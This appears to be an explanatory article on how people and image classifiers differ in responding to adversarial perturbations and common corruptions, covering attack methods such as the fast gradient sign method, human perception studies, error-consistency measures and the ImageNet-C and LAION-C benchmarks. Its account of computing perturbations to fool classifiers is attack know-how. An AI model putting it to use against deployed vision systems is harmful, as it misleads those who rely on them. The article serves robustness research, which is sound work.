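# The gap between human and machine perception when images are subtly or adversarially changed

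## What is the perception gap, and what counts as an imperceptible change?

The perception gap is the difference between how people and computer vision systems respond to an altered image, even though they often agree about ordinary photographs. Its best-known form concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one category from a fixed list. An attacker can change a picture too slightly for a person to see and still make a classifier name the wrong object, often with high confidence. Other alterations, such as fog, blur or a sticker, impair recognition to different degrees in people and machines. A perturbation is any change made to an input. An adversarial perturbation is one computed to make a particular model give a wrong answer, and the resulting picture is an adversarial example. Security engineers study adversarial examples because attackers could use them, while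 vision scientists study them as evidence about whether a network with a high test score recognises objects in anything like the way people do.

The usual illustration is a photograph of a giant panda, which is recognised as a panda both by people and by GoogLeNet, a neural network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. A person sees the same panda in the changed picture. The classifier labels it "gibbon", according to the picture's caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

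### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 to 255, though researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. Images in the widely used CIFAR-10 test set are 32 by 32 pixels, so each holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A classifier uses these values to compute a score for each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, each score is the sum of all the pixel values, each multiplied by a weight learned in training. A deep neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each.

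Every possible picture can be represented as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. An adversarial perturbation moves a picture a short distance across one of the model's boundaries, at a place where people see no change of category.

Attacks on simpler systems came before the panda example. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and others noted that spammers could beat linear spam filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported attacks on deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest perturbation to a picture that would make the network give a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network,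 so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the wrong label (a number that falls as the network assigns that label a higher probability). They adjusted the weighting until the network gave the wrong label.

The search worked on every sample Szegedy and colleagues tried. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading image network, classified them all as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Random noise did far less harm. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, computed perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. The perturbations also carried over from one model to another, so the effect did not depend on a single training run. A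 separately trained network with two hidden layers misclassified 47% of the images they had computed against a linear classifier, compared with 4.3% for random noise of about twice the size.

### Budgets and norms

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the image with a different photograph. The budget is part of the threat model, the stated rules about what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system.

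Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm, which reduces all the pixel changes to one number. The L-infinity norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, found by squaring every change, adding the squares and taking the square root. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) also describes L0, the number of pixels changed, and L1, the sum of the absolute changes. The common limit on CIFAR-10 is an L∞ norm of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the permitted set as {δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255}, where δ is the perturbation. This limit allows every pixel value to change at the same time, each by up to eight brightness steps.

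The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. With an L2 budget of 1, an attacker can change a single pixel value from 0 to 1, or change all 3,072 values by 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018 each, which is between four and five brightness steps. An L∞ budget of 8/255 rules out the first attack but lets every value change by nearly twice as much as in the second. Changing every value by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74.

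### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models are vulnerable to adversarial changes because they behave too much like linear models. Early guesses were that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting.

A linear score for a picture x is w·x, where w is a list of weights, so adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε (an L∞ limit), the way to raise the score most is to increase each pixel value by ε where its weight is positive and decrease it by ε where its weight is negative. The changes then all push the score up, by a total of ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

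Numbers make the point clearer. Let n be 3,072, let every weight have magnitude 0.01, and let the budget be 8/255, about 0.0314.

- Worst-case change: 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.
- Random change, with a coin flip deciding the direction for each value: typically 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017.

In the random case, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, so the net change in the score grows only with the square root of n. Suppose the score measures the lead of "panda" over "gibbon", and the lead is 0.5. The worst-case change eliminates that lead, while the random change, with the same L∞ and L2 norms, barely changes it. The worst-case change moves the score √n times as far as the random one, about 55 times here, regardless of the budget or the size of the weights. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, n is 150,528 and the ratio is about 388.

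A deep network has no single list of weights to read off, but it does have a gradient, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the network's loss rises as that value rises. One backward pass through the network supplies all of these rates. The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues built on this, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. If the networks were strongly nonlinear at this scale, one straight step should often fail, but it seldom did. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple linear-type classifier got 99.9% of the attacked digits wrong, and a deeper "maxout" network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole pixel range and plainly visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues noted that people still read such digits without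 difficulty. An adversarial perturbation can therefore be visible, as long as it doesn't change a person's answer.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the square-root rule also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary is flat enough near the picture. Random noise then has to be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation before it changes the label, where d is the number of input values. Their estimates fitted the deep networks they tested. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), gave a lower bound of 15 on this factor for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, compared with 50 under the square-root rule.

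Fawzi and colleagues also studied perturbations that are partly random and partly chosen by the attacker. When the attacker is confined to a randomly chosen subspace with only 1% of the dimensions, the shortest successful perturbation is about ten times as long as the unrestricted one. A perturbation of that length might still go unnoticed in a complex picture. Resistance to random noise is therefore a very weak test of a classifier's robustness. The linear account doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people ignore. Some researchers attribute this to "non-robust features" in the training data.

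### What a person can notice

A norm measures how much the numbers in an image file change, and it is the same wherever in the picture the changes fall, but their visibility depends on where they are. A pattern of eight brightness steps that disappears in grass or fur can show up as grain in a clear sky. *GreedyFool* (2020) demonstrates this by adding equally strong changes, in windows of 3 by 3 pixels, to smooth and textured parts of one picture. The changes are easy to spot in the smooth parts and difficult to spot in the textured parts. Vision scientists call this effect contrast masking or texture masking. Brightness and colour also affect visibility. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which aims to hide marks in pictures, adjusts its changes for the surrounding luminance and allows for the eye's greater sensitivity to shifts in red and green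 than in blue.

Norms can also be a poor measure of how visible a change is. Rotating a photograph slightly or sliding it sideways changes nearly every pixel value, so the norm is large, but almost no one will notice. If a few important edges are erased, the object may look different even though the norm is small. Both examples come from *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022). *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* makes the general point that closeness in norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

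Psychologists have a more suitable unit, the just-noticeable difference, which is the smallest change to a stimulus that an observer detects. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured it for perturbations of the kind used in attacks and for several artificial ones. Participants recruited online started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

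The L∞ norm did not track visibility, since the value at which people stopped varied with the shape of the change. On the cat, the median stopping point was 35 brightness steps when the change filled a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels, and 12 when it filled a square of 101 by 101. The L2 norm did no better. On the macaw, people noticed an adversarial pattern at a median L2 norm of about 1,049 (on the 0-to-255 scale), but noticed a change that pulled every value in the picture towards mid-range only at about 4,402.

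Sen and colleagues ran a test that rules out all such norms as measures of what people notice. They compared two perturbations of the cat image, one with changes scattered at random and the other with changes placed around the eyes. Each changed 288 red values by equal amounts, so every pixel norm assigns them the same size. The median stopping point was 62 for the scattered changes and 37 for those around the eyes, where people look.

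The study used only three photographs, and participants could look back at the original whenever they liked, which people can't do when they see only the altered picture. The finding against norms is still solid, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a single norm fits human vision. Researchers had adopted pixel norms without enough evidence that they match human perception. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had.

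In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) fixed the perturbation and measured how often people noticed it. Online participants saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and a second picture for one second, then answered "same" or "different". They answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, which serves as the baseline. The team collected about 1,000 answers for each attack at each of three strengths. LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations for the two pictures, predicted the answers well. When computed with AlexNet, it had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed each kind of attack.

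Sen and colleagues had also tried a distance based on a neural network, and it fitted their data badly. This conflicts less than it seems to with the correlation of 0.94, which is between averages, one for each attack at each strength. The earlier test used only the last hidden layer of a different network and compared individual thresholds, some for odd patterns such as scattered red dots. A distance can rank kinds of attack correctly and still be wrong about a particular picture, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of visibility may differ between images.

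Whether a change is imperceptible therefore depends on who is looking, the picture and the viewing conditions. Calling perturbations imperceptible because they stay within 8/255 is a convention, and only a viewing test can show whether people notice them.

### Four kinds of change

Perturbations can be sorted by whether people can see them, whether someone aimed them at a model, and whether people still give the image its original name. Together, these criteria separate four kinds of change that discussions of machine vision often treat as the same.

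| Kind of change | Aimed at a model? | Do people see it? | Do people still give the original name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible adversarial perturbation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visible adversarial perturbation, such as a patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or compression | No | Usually | Usually, until the damage is severe |
| Large change to the content | Sometimes | Yes | No |

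An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted pattern that makes a model misread the scene around it. People can see the patch but still identify the object correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore exclude patches from what they call the perceptual threat model, which contains only changes that people cannot see. They include patches in the broader "unrestricted" threat model, which contains any image that a classifier and a person label differently.

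Common corruptions such as fog are not designed to fool a particular network, so the linear arithmetic for random changes is a better guide to their effect than the arithmetic for worst-case changes, although real fog does not change each pixel independently at random. Corruptions also make images harder for people to recognize, and either people or machines can do better on them. Szegedy and colleagues found that noisy digits a person could hardly read were still classified correctly half the time. This suggests the machine may have done better than people, though nobody measured how well people did on those digits.

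If an attack changes a picture of a horse until people see a deer, a classifier that answers "deer" is correct, and a benchmark that still counts "horse" as the right answer will overstate the gap between human and machine perception. This can happen even within a standard limit on pixel changes. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that an attack had altered by at most 8/255 per pixel value, and estimated that roughly 10% no longer fitted their original labels. The human study was small, and the pictures were tiny and came from an attack on an unusually resistant network, so the figure may not apply to ordinary photographs or models.

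### Three meanings of "gap"

Most published comparisons of people and machines measure accuracy, the share of pictures each gets right. Under attack, the relevant measure is robust accuracy, the share a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each picture within the budget. Laidlaw and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 scored 94.8% on clean pictures and 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Adversarial training, or training on attacked pictures, raises robust accuracy. Comparing these figures with human scores takes some care because the attacker could compute the network's gradients but can't compute a person's.

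A person and a network with equal accuracy can also differ in which pictures they get wrong. Suppose each names 90 out of 100 photographs correctly. They may have failed on the same ten, perhaps because those are blurred or ambiguous, or each may have failed on a different ten. Error consistency, written κ, measures how much more often two observers err on the same pictures than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

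The third sense concerns where category boundaries lie. As a picture of a cat gradually morphs into a dog, two observers could switch from "cat" to "dog" at quite different points, even if they name every ordinary cat and dog alike. Adversarial perturbations are as relevant to this sense as to accuracy, because the size of the smallest one that changes the model's label is the distance from the picture to the model's nearest boundary.

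More accurate networks can do better on one measure of the perception gap and worse on another. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks of varying age and design and measured the smallest change (by L2 size) that altered each network's answer. More accurate networks needed larger changes (a rank correlation of 0.70). The team also compared the location of those changes with maps, drawn from human participants, of the parts of an image that people find useful for recognition, such as an animal's face. The more accurate the network, the less a successful attack coincided with those parts (a correlation of −0.53).

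## How can people and machines be given the same test?

An ImageNet classifier picks one of 1,000 labels, many of which are dog breeds or other categories that most people never learn to tell apart. It always gives an answer, whereas a person looking at the same picture might say "some kind of terrier", ask to see it again, or get bored partway through the test. Comparing the two scores means little until the experimenter has dealt with these differences, and most ways of doing so favour either the person or the machine.

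### Setting up the comparison

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people with sixteen ImageNet networks, using human data from earlier experiments. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog or chair. Broad categories avoid penalising people for not knowing a breed, but they also make the task easier for the networks, because confusing two terriers no longer counts as an error. A random guess is right one time in 16, compared with one in 1,000 on ImageNet's full list of categories, so scores from tests with different numbers of options aren't directly comparable.

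The network still produces 1,000 probabilities, which the experimenter must convert into one of the 16 answers. Geirhos and colleagues grouped the labels with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, so that every dog breed falls under "dog". They then averaged the probabilities within each category. Adding them would favour categories with many labels. Suppose "dog" covers 100 labels and "chair" covers 4, and a picture is so unclear that the network gives every label a probability of 0.001. Adding gives dog 0.1 and chair 0.004, while averaging gives both 0.001.

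The choice between adding and averaging can change the answer even when the network strongly favours one label. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to one breed of dog and 0.1 to one kind of chair. Adding gives "dog", but averaging gives "chair", because the 0.9 is divided by 100 dog labels (0.009) and the 0.1 by only 4 chair labels (0.025). Geirhos and colleagues call averaging optimal, which is right if the test shows each broad category equally often and every label had the same number of training pictures. The network would then have learned from 25 times as many pictures of dogs as of chairs, and averaging removes the resulting bias towards dogs.

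In a forced-choice test, people must pick one of the options and can't answer "I don't know". This puts them in the same position as the network, which always has a highest-scoring label. It also gives them credit for partial recognition. Someone who makes out only four legs, for example, can rule out "car" and guess among the animals.

Viewing time mainly affects the human score. People normally move their eyes around a picture, but 200 milliseconds leaves almost no time for that, whereas a standard network processes the picture in a single pass. A longer display would probably help people, especially with difficult pictures. Researchers use much briefer displays to test whether adversarial changes influence people at all.

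Practice trials let people learn the categories and the response buttons before their answers count. Without practice, a wrong click in the first few minutes looks the same in the data as a failure to recognise the object. But if people practise on foggy pictures and learn the right answers, they get training on fog that a network trained only on clear photographs has not had. Using clear practice pictures that don't reappear in the test avoids this problem.

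Attention checks remove people who aren't doing the task, and they can raise the human score. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, tested people online with garbled speech. In one experiment they occasionally played a plain tone, told listeners to click "Right" when they heard it, and excluded anyone who missed even one. That left 56 of 100 participants, with a mean accuracy of 70.6%. When they repeated the experiment with extra reminders about the tone, they excluded fewer people and the mean was 63.8%. The difference may be partly chance, but strict checks keep the most careful listeners, and networks go through no equivalent selection. Lepori and Firestone report that all their main results remained statistically significant when they included everyone.

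People also make more mistakes as they tire. If everyone sees the pictures in the same order, these mistakes will fall on the same pictures, and people will seem to find the same pictures difficult. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend a new random order for each participant.

### Counting shared errors

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared three sets of crowdsourced labels for CIFAR-10 pictures with the answers of thirteen models trained on such labels. The human labels were about 82% correct, and the models scored between 84.5% and 90.0%. The models tended to make the same mistakes as one another, but different mistakes from people. Although people scored lower overall, they were more accurate than a model when its confidence was low. Crowdsourced labels are a poor measure of how well people can see, so the different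 patterns of error are more informative here than the gap in accuracy.

Error consistency, κ, puts a number on such patterns:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck, κ counts that as agreement. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 0 means that they agree only as often as expected, 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a negative value means that they agree less often than expected.

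Suppose a person gets 90% of 100 pictures right and a model gets 80% right. Their expected agreement is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

If the person and the model agree on 80 of the 100 pictures, then κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 0.23. The person fails on 10 pictures and the model on 20. They both fail on five of the same pictures, compared with about two if their errors were independent.

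These accuracies also limit how high κ can go. Agreement is highest when all ten of the person's errors are among the model's twenty. The two still disagree on the model's other ten errors, so agreement can't exceed 0.90, and κ can't exceed 0.16 / 0.26 ≈ 0.62. κ can reach 1 only when the two accuracies are equal. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that many published comparisons between people and models involve very different accuracies, while two people usually have similar ones. Some of the extra consistency between people therefore comes from their similar accuracies.

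On the silhouette pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used, people averaged 75% correct and networks 54%. A person and a network with those scores can't have a κ above about 0.56, however similar their vision.

Klein and colleagues also give κ a concrete meaning by considering an observer that copies another's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and responds independently on the rest. If their accuracies are equal, κ is exactly the share copied. If the accuracies differ, κ is that share multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. The factor equals 1 when the copied observer is right half the time.

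Klein and colleagues advise aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%, because κ works poorly when errors are rare. κ is 0 if only one observer makes errors and undefined if neither does. Experimenters can get enough errors by degrading the images or by using controversial stimuli, which are images designed so that two models confidently label them differently.

The test also needs enough pictures. With 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in a widely used set of results published by Geirhos and others in 2021. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each observer. They reanalysed the 2021 results, which cover 52 models, by repeatedly drawing random samples of the trials and recalculating the scores. People were still more consistent with one another than models were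 with people, but no model was clearly separated from its neighbours in the ranking. The same problem affects Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour. On its error-consistency measure, any of the models ranked second to tenth could have been second best. A claim that one network makes slightly more human-like errors than another therefore deserves little weight without a confidence interval.

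### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, so no model can match all of them. Suppose ten people look at a blurred picture, and seven say "cat" and three say "dog". A model that gives one answer can agree with at most seven of them, so the noise ceiling for this picture is 70%. If the ceiling for a whole test is also 70%, a model that agrees with people 63% of the time has reached nine-tenths of what is possible. If everyone had given the same answer to every picture, the ceiling would be 100%, and 63% would be a serious shortfall.

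The ceiling is higher than the agreement between two people picked at random from the ten, who give the same answer 48 times out of 90, or about 53% of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer would therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

Many studies nevertheless use average human–human agreement as the ceiling, since it is easy to measure. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), which grades image damage by how difficult people find it, treats this average as an empirical upper bound. Brain-Score divides each model's κ by the κ between people for the same kind of picture. But a good enough model could exceed the average, so it is a benchmark rather than a ceiling. Dividing by it also does not correct for unequal accuracies, which lower a model's κ but hardly affect the κ between people.

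How good a model's score looks depends heavily on the benchmark. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found a κ of 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. ResNet-50 therefore reached about a fifth of the human benchmark, and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, did no better, at 0.066. If the benchmark were instead the maximum κ of 1, even a model that scored 0.30 would look like a failure, though its errors would match people's almost as well as another person's do.

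When people's errors have little in common, a model has little to match. Xu and colleagues found that people were much less consistent with one another on pictures so badly damaged that human accuracy was no better than guessing. A low model–human score on such pictures is not evidence of a perception gap.

### People know more than they report

Experimenters can read a machine's output directly, but a person's description of what they perceived leaves things out. Lepori and Firestone argue that researchers who rely on these descriptions will overstate the difference between people and machines. People may have partial knowledge that they can't put into words or don't think is worth mentioning. In an extreme case from neurology, patients with damage to the visual cortex can't say which way a line in front of them is tilted, but can answer correctly when asked whether it is horizontal or vertical.

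Lepori and Firestone use adversarial speech as their example. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and others made audio commands that a speech-recognition program recognized but people heard as noise. They passed ordinary synthetic speech through a "mangler", which removed the features of the sound that the program didn't use. They then asked listeners to write down what they heard, and reported that 0% understood the strongest version. Lepori and Firestone made new clips with the same code and gave people easier ways to show what they had understood. Each of their five experiments recruited 100 people online and had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

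In the first experiment, listeners heard each of 54 clips paired with the same clip played backwards, and chose which one contained English. The two had the same length, loudness and frequencies, and differed only in whether they followed the patterns of speech. Listeners chose correctly 70.6% of the time. A listener could choose correctly by picking the more speech-like of two noises, so in the second experiment listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was speech. They were right 62.2% of the time.

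Listeners could have produced either result without understanding a word. For the third experiment, Lepori and Firestone took the 20 phrases that listeners had most easily identified as speech and cut off the last word. After hearing "It is no use crying over spilled", for example, people chose between "milk" and a word that completed a different phrase. They were right 67.6% of the time. Seeing the options might have helped them make out the clip, so in the fourth experiment the options appeared only after it had finished. Accuracy was 67.8% overall, and 69.8% on trials where people listened only once. The fifth experiment used arithmetic problems such as "six minus two", where mishearing one word usually leads to the wrong answer, and people chose correctly 64.6% of the time.

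These scores are well above chance, but they show only limited understanding. If listeners knew the answer to some of the sums and guessed the rest, a score of 64.6% means they knew about 29% of them. The comparison with Carlini's 0% also involves different listeners and different phrases, since Lepori and Firestone didn't ask their participants to transcribe the clips. Still, the experiments refute the claim that people hear these clips only as meaningless noise, though they don't show that people perceive something in every adversarial attack. Some attacks on speech recognition use ultrasound, which people can't hear however sensitive the test is.

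Giving people an easy way to show an ability also strengthens the evidence for a real difference if they still can't do what the machine does.

### When forced choice overstates agreement

Giving people a short list of answers can also make them look more like machines than they are. The best-known dispute about this is over *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, in which Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that had fooled various networks, told them that a machine had identified each one as a familiar object, and asked them to guess the machine's label. Many of the images were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently names, such as a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". When people had to choose between the machine's label and one taken at random from another image, 98% of them picked the machine's label more often than chance.

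Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that this figure measures how many people beat chance, not how often they agreed with the machine. They calculated average agreement from the same data.

| What people chose between | Chance | Average agreement with the machine | People above chance, as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
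| Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Eight images resembling television static | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Nine digits, for an altered digit | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |

The last two columns differ most in the tests with 48 labels. In those tests, a person who matched the machine on only two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on one. By that rule, about 45% of people choosing labels at random would count as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 participants in those two tests matched it on even half the images.

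Average agreement of 10% is almost five times chance, so people were getting some information from the images. Dujmović and colleagues argue that most of it concerned simple features such as colour and curvature, which people used to rule out unlikely labels. To test this, they took ten of the images and chose wrong labels that shared each image's obvious features. For an image of a glowing orange curve, which the network called "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. A separate group, given random wrong labels for the same ten images, agreed 49.8% of the time. The network had more than 99% confidence in its labels when choosing from all 1,000 categories.

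Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this criticism. In one test, people had to choose between the machine's first and second choices of label, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for the golden blob, which colour alone couldn't distinguish. They agreed with the machine 61.6% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a network is 99% sure of one label, its second choice has almost no support and need not be the most tempting alternative for a person. This is a fair point, but they chose their own wrong labels by hand to be tempting, so the 28.5% comes from a deliberately difficult test, while the 49.8% comes from an easy one. *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), an earlier conference paper in the dispute, reports that agreement can range from well below chance to well above it, depending on choices such as which labels people see.

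The choice of images also affects the result. In the tests with 48 labels, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the images, and much of the remaining agreement came from a few images that looked like their labels, such as a pattern resembling a chain-link fence. Dujmović and colleagues then compared two images for each of ten categories, the most and least recognisable in a preliminary study. People did far better than chance on the most recognisable images and worse than chance on the least recognisable, although a network had given both images in each category the same label.

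The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* examined individual answers and found that people tended to answer "8" for the altered digits, whatever digit the machine had chosen. The other answers were spread so thinly that many could beat chance by accident. The post also counted only people whose own scores were significantly above chance, which reduced the share who agreed with the machine from 91% to 31.3% in the test using its first and second choices. That correction is probably too strict, because a person needed at least 32 matches out of 48 images to qualify, and most people whose true rate of agreement was around 60% would fall short.

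The same criticism applies to some of the adversarial-speech results. In the missing-word experiments, the wrong word came from an unrelated phrase, so a listener who caught only "crying" could reject "medicine" and choose "milk". The sums are harder to explain this way, though someone who heard only "minus" could still do better than chance by choosing the smaller number. Lepori and Firestone checked for this using only sums where that strategy gives the wrong answer, such as "nine minus zero" with 9 and 4 as the options. People answered 67.8% of them correctly.

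## On ordinary image damage, do people still recognise more than machines?

In 2018, people named the objects in damaged photographs more accurately than the leading neural networks did, for almost every kind of damage tested. By 2025, the best networks matched or beat the best people in a test of unfamiliar distortions, although many networks still trailed the average person. People and networks also differ in which pictures they get wrong, and that difference has narrowed less than the gap in accuracy.

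### How ImageNet-C scores a network

The standard test of common corruptions, ImageNet-C, comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test photographs, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as JPEG compression). Each kind comes in five strengths, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), says that a network should not be trained on any of the 75, because the aim is to measure how well it handles unfamiliar damage.

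Some kinds of damage are harsher than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet. For one kind of damage, the corruption error is

CE = (sum of the network's error rates at the five strengths) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five strengths).

The average over all 15 kinds of corruption is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better. Research groups have used slightly different versions of this procedure, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out, so small differences between published scores may mean little.

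A network can lower its mCE just by being better at clean photographs. The relative corruption error corrects for this by subtracting each network's error rate on clean pictures before dividing. Suppose AlexNet misnames 45% of clean pictures and, on average, 75% of foggy ones, while a newer network misnames 25% and 55%. The newer network's corruption error for fog is 55/75, or about 73%, which looks like progress. But fog raises both networks' error rates by 30 percentage points, so the relative corruption error is 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness to corruption hardly changed between AlexNet and the later ResNet family.

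None of these scores involves people. An mCE of 60% measures a network against AlexNet, and a person could do better or worse than the network.

### The human lead in 2018

Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three well-known networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) on twelve kinds of image degradation. They collected about 83,000 answers from people in a laboratory. People were more robust than the networks to nearly all twelve kinds. As the damage became more severe, people and networks also differed more in their errors.

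They then trained networks on damaged pictures. These networks consistently beat people on the exact kind of damage used in training but did extremely badly on other kinds. So the damaged pictures still held enough information for a network to name the object, and people's advantage was that they could cope with damage without special training. Any later claim that machines have caught up therefore depends on which images the machines were trained on.

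*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) followed with a larger comparison, which includes human data on 17 kinds of altered image. Later researchers cite it as evidence that the difference in error consistency (κ) was narrowing.

### Why the old corruptions became familiar

The networks of 2018 were trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million photographs, most of them clean. Many newer ones are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, where blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images are common. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such networks on anything new. A network trained on thousands of blurry snapshots may score well on blur only because it has already seen similar images.

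They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related concepts, and easily found pictures with similar damage. They also used a network's internal activations to measure the distance between sets of images. ImageNet-C was about 40 units from LAION, and their own new test images were about 70. Their third argument is that web-trained networks do much worse on the new images. This is the weakest of the three, because even familiar damage can make an image hard to recognise by destroying the information in it.

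Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, take the opposite view, that noise, blur and weather effects are typically absent from standard training sets. They suggest this is why, in their tests of 36 models, larger training sets helped only moderately with ImageNet-C but a great deal with drawings, paintings and other artistic versions of objects. Li and colleagues' account of what web collections contain is better supported, because they searched the training data for damaged pictures and Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues did not.

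However, familiarity has not made ImageNet-C easy. In tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, a strong model trained on two billion web images still lost about 30% of its clean accuracy when the damage was strongest. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet lost about 65%.

### LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are too strange to be common even on the web:

- **Mosaic** cuts the picture into tiles and replaces each with another photograph of similar average colour.
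- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls the colour channels apart, like a faulty video signal.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture in short, bent strokes, each in the average colour of the area it covers.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 by 14 grid.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures, which hide between 62% and 93% of the object on average.
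- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs, which hide between 66% and 92% of the object.

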